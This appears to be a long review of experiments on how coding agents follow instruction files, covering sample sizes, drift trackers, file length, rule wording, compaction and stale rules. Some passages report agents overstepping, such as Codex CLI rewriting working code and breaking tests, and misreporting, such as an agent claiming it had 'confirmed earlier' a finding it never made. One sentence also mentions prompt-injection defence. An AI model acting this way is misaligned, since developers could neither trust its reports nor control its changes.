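Small samples still leave the failure rate uncertain. If the agent follows the rule in 20 runs out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 17%. The ten runs per version suggested earlier for Vincent's deleted tests would also be too few. If Claude deletes tests in one run out of five, an edit that has no effect still has an 11% chance of producing ten runs without a deletion. The formula gives 32 runs per version.

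Running both versions on the same set of several tasks further reduces the number of runs needed, because neither version can happen to get harder tasks. Suppose the old version solves 60 tasks out of 100 and the new one solves 50, but they get the same result on 80 of them. Of the other 20, only the old version solves 15 and only the new one solves five. With that much agreement, a developer needs about 150 tasks, each run once with each version, instead of 390. The reduction comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, so repeating a single task doesn't provide it.

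Bjarnason and colleagues' results also show that scores vary less when every run uses the same tasks. In one set-up, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on average. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across runs on the same 500 tasks, compared with about 2.2 points expected by chance if each run had used 500 newly drawn tasks. *DeltaSelect* (2026) builds on this by choosing a fixed set of benchmark tasks only for comparing a baseline with one candidate.

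The developer also has to choose the measure before looking at the results. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 across 2,837 tasks from one person's work and ran 529 statistical tests. At the 5% level, about 26 of those would look significant even if the models behaved identically. Only 21 remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns against picking the best run after seeing the results.

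### Fifty-two runs that couldn't settle the question

William Shoffner built a scanner that scores how easily an agent can find its way around a repository. *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't* describes how Shoffner tested whether a better score saves money. Shoffner made two copies of one project at the same commit and added three files to one of them, including an AGENTS.md and a description of the architecture. Claude Code then answered questions about the code, with identical prompts for both copies. Shoffner set the success criteria in advance and alternated which copy went first. Alternating mattered because the first run of every batch cost more, whichever copy it used.

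On a hard question, the agent took in an average of 9,387 new tokens without the extra files and 5,444 with them. Shoffner was excited by this 42% reduction but later retracted the claim. A second batch of runs without the files, on the same question and the same code, averaged 4,620. The two batches without the files differed by more than the supposed effect of adding them.

The ten control runs ranged from 2,554 to 15,417 tokens, mostly because the agent, near the end, either opened a 713-line file in full or searched it and read a small part. Shoffner justifies the retraction by pointing out that the average with the files falls inside the range of the control runs. This test is crude, because an average can fall inside that range and still reflect a real difference. But a more careful calculation also supports the retraction. Against all ten control runs, the saving shrinks to about 1,560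 tokens, with a standard error of about 2,600.

The control runs have a standard deviation of about 4,700 tokens, so detecting even a true saving of 42% would take about 40 runs of each version, and Shoffner had five of each in that comparison. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that the files save no tokens. It also couldn't test whether they improve accuracy, because all 52 answers were correct. Shoffner plans to record a yes-or-no result, whether the agent opens a large file in full, and to use a task the agent sometimes fails.

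### Confirming that the agent received the change

Before the first run, Shoffner scored both copies with the scanner and got 66 for the plain one and 95 for the one with extra files. Without this check, a null result could have meant that the files were missing. But the check covered only the repository, so it didn't show what the agent read.

In 20 of the runs, the agent had no local copy and had to fetch files from a web server. *I Put One Example in a Prompt* reports that Shoffner checked the server's log after ten of these runs and found 70 requests, 39 for folder listings and 31 for source files. The agent had never opened AGENTS.md, the README or any other document, so those runs couldn't measure how the documents affect an agent that reads them. The output didn't reveal the problem because the answers were correct.

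Shoffner blames the prompt, which explained that an address ending in a slash returns a folder listing and gave the source folder as an example. The agent then browsed folders, whereas with a local copy it had first looked for AGENTS.md. The explanation is plausible, but the two conditions also differed in the tools available, and Shoffner hasn't rerun the test with neutral wording. Shoffner acknowledges this in the account of the 52 runs but treats the example as the cause in the later post.

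Even in the local runs, the agent read only part of the documentation. It printed the first 60 lines of a 142-line AGENTS.md, so it missed the section most relevant to the question. It never opened the architecture file. Shoffner concludes that anything below line 60 may as well not exist. That conclusion applies to files the agent opens by command, not to a CLAUDE.md that Claude Code loads at launch.

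A developer comparing two versions of CLAUDE.md should confirm in each run that the right version reached the model. The `InstructionsLoaded` hook shows only that a file loaded, so each version also needs its own secret string. For documents that the agent has to open, the developer can check the session log for read commands. The developer shouldn't simply throw out runs in which the agent didn't open the document, because the agent may have been careless in other ways in those runs too. It is safer to report the result for all runs first, along with the share in which the agent read the document.

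### Public trackers

Few developers will pay for hundreds of runs, but some organisations publish results from repeated tests of the same agents. The best-known tracker for Claude Code is MarginLab's. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, each day it runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming problems, directly in Claude Code. It reports the share solved by day, week and month, along with tokens, cost, running time and tool calls.

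| Period | Tasks | Change needed to count as significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 50 | ±13.8 points |
| Week | 350 | ±4.8 points |
| Month | 1,400 | ±2.3 points |

The daily figure can reliably detect only a very large drop. If the agent really got worse by 13.8 points, the result would cross the threshold on only about half of days. The thresholds also appear to be calculated as if the baseline were exact. For a comparison of two single days, both noisy, the margin would be nearly 20 points.

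MarginLab's tracker has a limited track record. In late January 2026, it showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 points over the previous month. A member of the Claude Code team responded that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th. That fault can't explain most of the drop, because three bad days out of 30 would lower a monthly average by 4 points only if the success rate on those days fell by about 40 points.

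The tracker did worse at detecting changes in the spring. On 6 April, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that it was "reporting Nominal". Two of the changes that Anthropic later confirmed were live that day, the lower default effort and the bug that discarded reasoning. The bug needed an idle session, so a benchmark that works straight through its tasks would never trigger it. The effort change had been in place for a month, so "Nominal" suggests that it lowered scores on these tasks by at most a few points, or that the tracker wasn't using the default setting. The word limits came later, and the 3% drop that Anthropic measured from them is too small to detect reliably even with a full week of MarginLab's data.

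MarginLab also doesn't fix the harness version. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes it as always using the latest Claude Code release and the top model. That matches what most users have, but a drop in performance could come from either the model or the harness.

AI Stupid Level instead tests models through the API, without Claude Code. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes seven coding tasks with seven attempts each, every four hours. A detector checks the daily results for sustained declines and ignores single bad days. As of 13 November, after 50 to 52 days of results, it had found no sustained decline in Opus 5. But seven tasks cover very little of what developers do. And none of the spring's three changes to Claude Code affected the API, so this tracker would have missed them however many attempts it made.

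Neither tracker tests whether an agent follows a project's own instruction file, so steady results on either one are weak evidence that a developer's problem is imaginary.

### What pinning can't hold still

A developer can pin the harness, the prompt and the code, but a vendor can change how it serves a model without changing the model's version name. Willison (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 got worse for some requests for 56.5 hours in August 2025, after Anthropic updated the software that runs its models. The model's name stayed the same. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka pinned their harness versions and model names, but they warn that the build, load and routing behind a hosted model can still change at any time.

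If the developer runs the old CLAUDE.md on Monday and the new one on Thursday, a server fault that starts on Tuesday will look like an effect of the edit. Alternating the two versions protects against this, because a fault then affects both about equally. Running an open model on one's own hardware avoids faults on the vendor's servers but doesn't eliminate variation. Two of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested ran locally, and their scores still varied from run to run.

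Alternation couldn't have answered Vanik's question about February, because nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the model as it was served then. But a developer can run a small set of fixed tasks every month and keep the results. If the compliance rate drops, the developer can install the old harness version and alternate it with the current one on the same day. If the old version does clearly better, the update is the likely cause. If both do equally badly, the update is an unlikely cause, and the developer should check the served model and anything else on the machine that has changed since the baseline.

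## Experiments on the instruction file and session length

When an agent breaks a rule in an instruction file that has loaded, the developer usually edits the file. The common advice is to keep it short, put the key rules first and remove contradictions. Anthropic suggests a maximum of 200 lines and the company HumanLayer about 300, but Anthropic's older guidance on long prompts recommends putting instructions at the end. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, May 2026) tested such advice by changing one feature of the file at a time, which McMillan notes nobody had done before.

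### One comment in 1,650 sessions

McMillan's CLAUDE.md required Claude Code to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A script checked every new or modified function for the comment. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, which produced 16,050 functions. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a web application template, with 50 sessions for each version of the file, ten on each of five tasks. In the sessions without an instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so Claude did not add it by chance.

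To test contradictions, McMillan put a competing rule in AGENTS.md: "Do not add non-documentation comments inside function bodies." Claude Code didn't yet read AGENTS.md by itself, so CLAUDE.md imported it.

| What McMillan varied | Versions | Functions with the comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
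| Arrangement of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two nested CLAUDE.md files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The shortest file had the lowest compliance rate, the opposite of what we would expect if the advice to keep files short were right. Even with a 25-line file, Claude left the comment out of 40% of functions.

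A null result like this can mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to find one. To distinguish the two, McMillan used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The data favour "no effect" by about ten to one for file length and about 19 to one for the contradicting rule. These ratios depend on how large an effect one expected beforehand, but they stayed above four to one under every assumption McMillan tried. This is evidence that neither file length nor the contradicting rule mattered here, although the calculation for length tested only for a steady trend from short files to long ones.

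McMillan detected no difference from a rule's position in the file or from the arrangement of files, but there could still be one. Compliance dropped by an estimated 5.9 percentage points from the top of the file to the bottom, with a margin of error of 5.9 points on either side, so the true drop could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 12 points. These results don't support McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects above about six points. The same problem applies to the nested files, which scored six points below a single CLAUDE.md. Putting an important rule at the top has no downside, and these results are no reason to stop doing it.

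The length result also covers a narrow range. McMillan puts 250 lines at two to three thousand tokens, so even the 500-line file would take up only a few per cent of a 200,000-token context window. The script scored only one rule, so the experiment shows that extra text didn't make Claude follow that rule less often, but it doesn't show how many of the other rules Claude followed.

### Later functions and different tasks

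The largest effect was one that McMillan hadn't set out to test. Each further function that Claude wrote in a session went with 5.6% lower odds of compliance, an odds ratio of 0.944. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a compliance rate of 90% means odds of 9. If the effect were constant, ten more functions would give:

9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.06, or a compliance rate of about 83.5%

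From 64%, which is close to the average in these sessions, the same ten functions would bring the rate down to 50%.

The effect varied, though. The table shows it separately for the three tasks in which Claude wrote many functions. The last column gives the result of the same calculation for each task, starting from 90%.

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the comment | Odds ratio per further function | 90% after ten more functions |
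| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a status endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% | – | – |
| Build a button | 1.2 | 84.4% | – | – |
| Add a sign-in system | 16.0 | 72.7% | 1.005 | 90% |
| Rework the sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | 0.955 | 85% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% | 0.831 | 59% |

In the sign-in task, compliance fell and then recovered, so the average trend is flat. In the dashboard task, the share of functions in component files (reusable pieces of a page) that had the comment was 98% among the first three functions, 66% among the next twelve and 14% after that. The rate stayed high throughout for functions in page and layout files. The mix of functions also changed as sessions went on, so the data can't separate the effect of having already written a lot of code from the effect of the kind of code that tends to come late. Separating them would require getting Claude to write the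 same function early in some sessions and late in others.

McMillan noticed this pattern while looking through the results and treats it as exploratory until someone independently replicates it. Compliance also declined on a second, larger codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6.

Gradual forgetting doesn't obviously explain the omissions either. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came as early as the fourth function, and Claude then included the comment in 55% of the functions that followed. McMillan's counts imply that at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three longer tasks had an omission, so a developer who used this comment as a canary and restarted at the first miss would have abandoned almost all of them.

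The choice of task affected compliance more than anything McMillan changed in the file. The sidebar and dashboard tasks involved similar numbers of functions, but their compliance rates were 26.2 points apart. The largest difference between two file lengths was 7.7 points. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code, but the two tasks also differ in many other ways, and McMillan declines to conclude that agents follow rules less well when they edit than when they write from scratch.

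The rate also varied with the codebase and the model. With the same file, it was 67.7% on the template and 56.7% on the larger codebase. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 54.9% on the template, despite being the more capable model. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with adaptive thinking on, and 38 of its 150 sessions produced a question instead of any code.

Claude explicitly mentioned the rule in 112 of the 1,150 Sonnet sessions on the template that had an instruction file, but 28% of the functions in those 112 sessions still lacked the comment. An agent that acknowledges a rule is therefore only a little more likely to follow it.

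### The wording of the rule

McMillan kept the wording of the rule the same throughout, whereas Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied the wording in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, using a Python version of the same comment. They took 86 tasks from ten repositories that already had an instruction file and added one of four wordings of the rule as the last line of that file. They ran each combination three times and counted a session as compliant only if every function had the comment.

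| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Add the comment" to every function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with the audit system as the reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify" a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify" a function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

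The Claude models ran in Claude Code, while the two open models ran in another harness, Qwen Code, so the open models' low rates could come from the models, the harness or both.

The conditional wording did worse than the direct wording for the first three models. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never complied, so the wordings couldn't be compared for that model. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that with an "if", the agent has to judge whether the condition applies before it can follow the rule. The "never" wording did very badly with Sonnet 5, which fits Vincent's impression that models follow such rules poorly, but with Opus 5 it wasn't detectably worse than the direct wording.

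Giving a reason for an instruction made no difference with Opus 5, lowered compliance with Sonnet 5 and raised it with gpt-oss-120b. Zarzycki's census had left open whether reasons change what agents do, and the answer seems to depend on the model. If a team's members share one file but use different agents, the same reason may raise compliance for some and lower it for others.

Tsuchida and colleagues wrote only one sentence in each style, so the differences may come from those particular sentences rather than the styles. Their "never" sentence is also an unusual prohibition, because the agent obeys it by adding something. The results may differ for a rule such as "never use npm", which the agent obeys by not doing something.

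### Whether a comment can stand in for other rules

McMillan deliberately picked a trivial rule. Claude can't misunderstand it, following it takes no effort, and a script can check it, so any omission can only be a failure to apply the rule. In that respect, it's a good way to test whether a file's layout matters.

The compliance rates themselves don't carry over to other rules. Most of Yang and colleagues' agents usually disclosed their use of AI but almost never refused banned work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) also found significant differences between categories of instruction in real commits. A marker comment isn't necessarily an easy rule to follow, because nothing in the surrounding code suggests writing `// @tracked`, whereas an agent in a pnpm project can tell from the lockfile which package manager to use.

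It's less clear whether the absence of an effect carries over to other rules and files. A long file might have no effect on a rule about a one-line comment but still make the agent overlook a rule that applies only in certain situations. The content of the extra lines might also matter. McMillan's filler covered the topics that real files cover, but the results might differ for a file in which forty rules all apply to the same edit.

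The opposing evidence comes from benchmarks that test many rules at once. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 707 instructions from 50 AI applications, with an average of 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements each. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, met 59.8% of the requirements. No model met every requirement in more than 27.2% of the instructions. Scores generally fell as instructions got longer or contained more requirements, and almost no response to an instruction over 6,000 words met every requirement.

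Those models are now old, and AGENTIF doesn't involve an agent working in a codebase. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Claude Code and two other harnesses. Its 217 tasks have an average of 33 checks each, covering system prompts, tool descriptions and users' requests as well as instruction files. The eight models tested passed 80–86% of individual checks but passed every check in only 10–28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures.

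An agent can follow each rule 86% of the time but all 33 in only 28% of tasks without the rules interfering with each other. If failures were independent, it would follow all 33 in fewer than 1% of tasks. The actual 28% is much higher, which means that failures cluster in certain tasks. With independent failures, the agent would need to follow each rule 99.7% of the time to get all 33 right in nine tasks out of ten. The scores from Ding and colleagues therefore explain why a developer with a long list of rules sees one broken in most sessions, but they don't show that deleting ten rules would make the agent better at following the others.

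Qi and colleagues' finding on length has a similar weakness. Adding requirements automatically lowers the chance of a perfect response, and their longer instructions came from different applications, which may be harder. McMillan avoided both problems by changing the length while keeping the rule and the tasks the same.

Adding requirements to the same request one at a time would give better evidence. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) cites FollowBench, which does this, along with other benchmarks in which models followed instructions less well as the number of instructions grew. The paper therefore treats a project's rules as having to fit within a limited budget. These benchmarks were general tests of language models. An equivalent for coding agents would use McMillan's design but replace the filler with rules that a script can also check.

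AGENTIF agrees more closely with Tsuchida and colleagues on conditional requirements. In AGENTIF, o1-mini met 59.8% of plainly stated requirements but only 37.5% of those that applied under some condition. Qi and colleagues then retested four of the models on conditional requirements they had failed, this time with the condition removed. The model succeeded in more than 30% of these cases, so it could follow the rule but had misjudged whether it applied. A pnpm rule is also conditional, because the agent has to recognise that it's about to change a dependency.

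### Following a file and benefiting from it

An agent can follow an instruction file faithfully and still produce no better code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) measured both whether agents followed these files and whether the files improved their code. The researchers built CTXbench, a set of 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written an instruction file, and also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, where no such files existed. Four agents attempted each task without a file and with one the agent had generated itself, and on CTXbench also with the developers' file.

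The agents generally followed the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap exists because the projects whose files mention uv are the ones that use it, but agents also used uv more with a file than without one on the same tasks. These figures count how often agents used uv, not how often they complied, so an agent that used uv once and the alternative pip twice would still have added to the total.

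Success, measured by whether the resulting code passed tests, hardly changed:

| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success | p-value | Change in average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated by the agent | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated by the agent | CTXbench | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | CTXbench | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the three changes in success is significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The 19% is the average of the four agents' increases, which range from about 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to 42% for GPT-5.2.

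Agents cost more to run with a file because they ran more tests, searched more and opened more files. GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files. Descriptions of the codebase, which vendors often recommend including, didn't help the agents find the relevant code any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini used extra steps to locate and reread an instruction file that was already in its context window.

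Gloaguen and colleagues conclude in the conference version that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder and that developers should include only minimal requirements. The rise in cost supports this conclusion. The success rates neither support nor refute it, because the experiment didn't compare a minimal file with a full one and found no significant effect of file length.

The tests also don't measure most of what these files are for, such as getting the agent to follow code conventions. A developer who wants pnpm because the rest of the team uses it benefits when the agent uses it too, even if it doesn't pass more tests.

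Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, looked at correctness again in July, with 17 tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) and Codex CLI (with GPT-5.5) attempted the tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 288 evaluated runs. (Claude Code skipped two of the tasks to save money.)

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
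| Whole AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Project documentation to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri puts the largest plausible effect below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex CLI, but warns that this doesn't prove the conditions are equivalent. Most tasks either passed every time or failed every time, so the file had little chance to change the results. Khatri's simulation suggests that this design would miss a true 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

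Khatri read the failed runs that had come closest to passing and found that the agents lacked skill more than knowledge. In one, the agent's code was supposed to refresh a sign-in token before it expired, but it tried again after a failure instead. An ordinary AGENTS.md would not contain that design decision. When Khatri reran the two tasks where a convention seemed most likely to help, adding the file never turned a failing task into a passing one.

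One file did save time, the AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler. It includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per session without the file and 2.44 times with it, and sessions with the file were about ten minutes shorter. Khatri found this after the experiment, on five tasks, and Codex CLI's times didn't change, so it's only a hint. But it's plausible that instruction files help when they contain information the agent would otherwise learn slowly or not at all.

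Other evaluations disagree. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) lists one in which rules files improved task success, one in which they cut running time and output, and one in which they didn't measurably change correctness. Khatri suggests this may be because a file can only make a visible difference on tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and those tasks differ between agents. Six of the 15 shared tasks were of this kind for one agent but not the other.

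### A decision lost in compaction

McMillan ran every session from a single prompt and didn't study compaction, which can change an agent's behaviour much more abruptly than a few extra functions can. *Wait...what was I doing?*, by Woolford and Suzuki, follows one session in which compaction caused such a change.

The user worked in the coding agent Pi and complained that text copied with the mouse came out with stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, which ran the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could reach Pi's own copy function and clean the text on its way to the clipboard. It stated this decision in its reasoning. Pi then compacted the conversation before the agent had written any of the extension. Afterwards the agent concluded that no such access existed, built a workaround, and told the user that the mouse copy couldn't be intercepted. When the user pushed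 back, the agent found the original route again. (Claude Sonnet was playing the user, but nobody had arranged the session to make compaction fail.)

Woolford and Suzuki saved the state of the session just before the compaction and restarted it from there many times, changing only the method:

- Pi's default has the model write a summary under fixed headings. The model doesn't see its earlier reasoning when it does so.
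- pi-vcc, a popular extension, shortens the record by fixed rules into a digest of early requests, files and the most recent stretch of work. The agent can search older entries, but not its reasoning.
- TC, which Woolford designed, keeps everything the user and the agent wrote to each other, word for word, and reduces each tool call to one line. It also explains to the agent what is missing and provides a search tool that reaches the old reasoning.

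A run counted as keeping its direction if the agent's committed code changed Pi's own mouse copy, as it had planned.

| Method | Model | Runs that kept the direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No compaction | Qwen3.8-27B | 15 of 15 |
| TC | Qwen3.8-27B | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| TC without the explanation to the agent | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| TC without access to old reasoning | Qwen3.8-27B | 40 of 70 (57%) |
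| Pi's default summary | Qwen3.8-27B | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| pi-vcc | Qwen3.8-27B | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| TC without access to old reasoning | GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Pi's default summary | GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 of 20 |

The 15 uncompacted runs matter most for the diagnosis because they show that the agent would have carried on with its plan without compaction. Compaction, rather than ordinary variation, therefore explains a change of direction in the other runs. TC did significantly better than both alternatives. Woolford has an obvious interest in that result, but the two researchers registered their predictions in advance, and the models scored the code without any indication of which method had produced it.

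Removing the explanation did not detectably lower TC's rate in 35 runs. TC stayed ahead of the other two methods even without access to the old reasoning. The decision was written only in that reasoning, so something else must have preserved it. Woolford and Suzuki think the agent could infer its plan from what it said and did after making the decision, such as a sentence about checking how the extension connects to Pi's interface. TC keeps that sentence, which the other methods usually drop.

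Pi's summaries also introduced errors. In 26 of the 35 that Qwen wrote, it stated flatly that an extension couldn't intercept the copy, although the agent had already concluded the opposite. Some agents then mistook this claim for their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no public way in. Qwen's negative summaries didn't clearly predict the outcome, and in several runs the agent overturned the summary's conclusion. GPT-6.1 Terra presented the work as a finished investigation in every summary, and its agents never returned to the plan. If a developer asks such an agent why it changed its mind, it may sound sincere but cite a test that never took place.

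This evidence comes from one decision in one session, mostly with a small model, and concerns a plan rather than a standing rule. But Woolford and Suzuki cite other 2026 work on rules that has similar findings. In one study, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, far more often than descriptions of what to build. In another, agents later broke the side constraints that a summary had left out. A ban on npm that a developer types into the chat, rather than the root CLAUDE.md, is this kind of instruction.

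Unlike Pi's default, Claude Code warns the agent that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. Woolford and Suzuki didn't test whether this lets an agent recover a decision it made an hour earlier.

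## Experiments in which rules conflict with the code or the task

In most of the experiments so far, the agent could follow the rule and still finish the task, so a missing `// @tracked` comment was simply an omission. In real projects, a rule in CLAUDE.md often conflicts with the existing code, the request or another line in the same file. Whatever the agent does then goes against one of them, and a developer who has only that one in mind will think the agent disobeyed.

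### An instruction file that no longer matches the code

Suppose a team switches from printing progress messages to Python's logging module but leaves "Use print() for progress messages" in CLAUDE.md. The agent now reads that line at the start of every session, but every module it opens contradicts it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites evidence that such outdated instructions are common. In one study of 356 public repositories, an automated checker found that 23.0% had instruction files mentioning code the project no longer contained. For 24 days, the AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex CLI repository included an instruction to update a deleted document.

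To see what agents do in this position, Xu and Wu wrote 40 small Python projects of three to eight modules. Each had passing tests, an instruction file and a feature request that described only the desired behaviour. Building each feature required four or five choices between the convention in the instruction file and a different one that the existing code used consistently. The 16 kinds of choice included logging, file paths, string formatting, imports, configuration and the representation of money.

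Each kind of choice appeared in both directions, so in some projects the file asked for print and the code used logging, and in others it was the reverse. Otherwise the results could have reflected the models' habits, which are strong. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four agents a small web project with no relevant examples to copy and six choices between equally valid ways of writing the code. The agents shared the same preference on all six and departed from it in only one of 360 runs. Habits also get in the way of rules. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, found that all 12 models they tested scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that oppose what models do unprompted than on rules overall. (A language model gave most of those verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it only 62.1% of the time, so the direction is more reliable than the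 size.)

Claude Code (running Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each attempted the 40 projects four times, twice with the project unchanged and twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. A script classified each choice by examining the code the agent had added.

Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of the 720 choices matched the outdated file, 4.2% matched the existing code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%. Both agents mostly followed the file on 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed it less than half the time. Each kind of choice appeared in both directions, so a model that always stored money the same way would match the file in about half the cases. Habit could therefore explain these two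 exceptions as easily as attention to the existing code.

Claude Code's final reply mentioned the conflict in 79 of the 80 runs, yet 86.2% of the choices in those 79 runs followed CLAUDE.md over the existing code. In one reply, the agent treated the existing code as outdated, listing four modules that "still use logging, pathlib, str.format() and absolute imports", contrary to CLAUDE.md.

Codex CLI pointed out the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, the agent replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with plain text constants because AGENTS.md specified them, so the original tests could no longer import `Column`. A developer who had forgotten that line in AGENTS.md would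 probably report that the agent had rewritten working code for no reason.

An earlier experiment measured what such a file costs. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, used conventions where one form is clearly better, such as storing money as whole cents instead of fractions. When a written standard and the code disagreed, agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it demanded the worse form. A further comparison used ten trials per condition and 3,385 scored decisions:

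| What the agent had | Decisions written in the better form |
| --- | --- |
| A correct standard, with code that agreed | 100% |
| Good code and no standard | 33% |
| Good code and a standard demanding the worse form | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That is right for a file that is wrong on every point they scored. But most real files probably have one or two outdated lines among many good ones, and deleting the whole file would also remove the good ones.

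### Why agents side with the file

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how each source reaches the model. The harness puts the instruction file in the context window as an instruction, and Claude Code prefaces it with a statement that it overrides default behaviour. The existing code arrives only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take over an agent. On this account, the same training makes an outdated line in CLAUDE.md outrank the code it once described. Claude Code's statement can't be essential to the behaviour, because Codex CLI has no such text and followed the file more often.

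The account correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction putting the code first would reverse the result. But a simpler explanation makes the same predictions. Teams often write down a new convention before converting the old code, so a rule that contradicts the code may look to an agent like a decision the team hasn't finished carrying out. Nothing in these projects indicated to the agent which source was newer.

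A fairly simple experiment, which Xu and Wu didn't run, could distinguish between the two explanations by moving the stale line from CLAUDE.md to a document that the agent has to open itself. If agents follow the line because of how they rank sources, they should follow it far less often after the move, because it would now arrive as tool output, like the code. If they follow it because they take written rules as the team's current wishes, they should still follow it over the code.

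A pilot by Huang and colleagues shows that placement matters when two instructions contradict each other. They put opposing rules in different places and ran 916 sessions with nine older models. Rules in the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's request tied for first, followed by rules in tool descriptions and then rules in descriptions of skills (reusable sets of instructions that an agent can load). The pilot used only four pairs of conflicting rules, and three of the nine models didn't reproduce the full order. Still, it gives developers no reason to expect a request typed into the chat to override a contrary line in CLAUDE.md.

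### A sentence that puts the code first

The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the conventions in the existing code when a project's documentation disagreed with it, and to point out in the final reply each inconsistency the agent found. With this sentence in the personal instruction file, 91.4% of choices matched the code.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
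| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices matching the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

This is a very large effect for one sentence, and it is strong evidence that the agents could follow the code all along but lacked an instruction about which source should prevail. However, the sentence contains two requests, and Xu and Wu didn't test them separately. The request to report inconsistencies can't have made much difference for Claude Code, since that agent was already reporting them while following the file. For Codex CLI, having to look for inconsistencies may have contributed.

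The bigger limitation is that the instruction file was the outdated source in every project. Zhu and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the developer wants something new and the code represents the past. All six existing request handlers in their project did something one way, such as returning identifiers as numbers, and the developer wanted the next handler to return them as text. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol each attempted two tasks of this kind:

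| What the agent was given | Runs that passed the tests and used the new form |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the new form | 0 of 60 |
| A code example of the new form | 38 of 60 |
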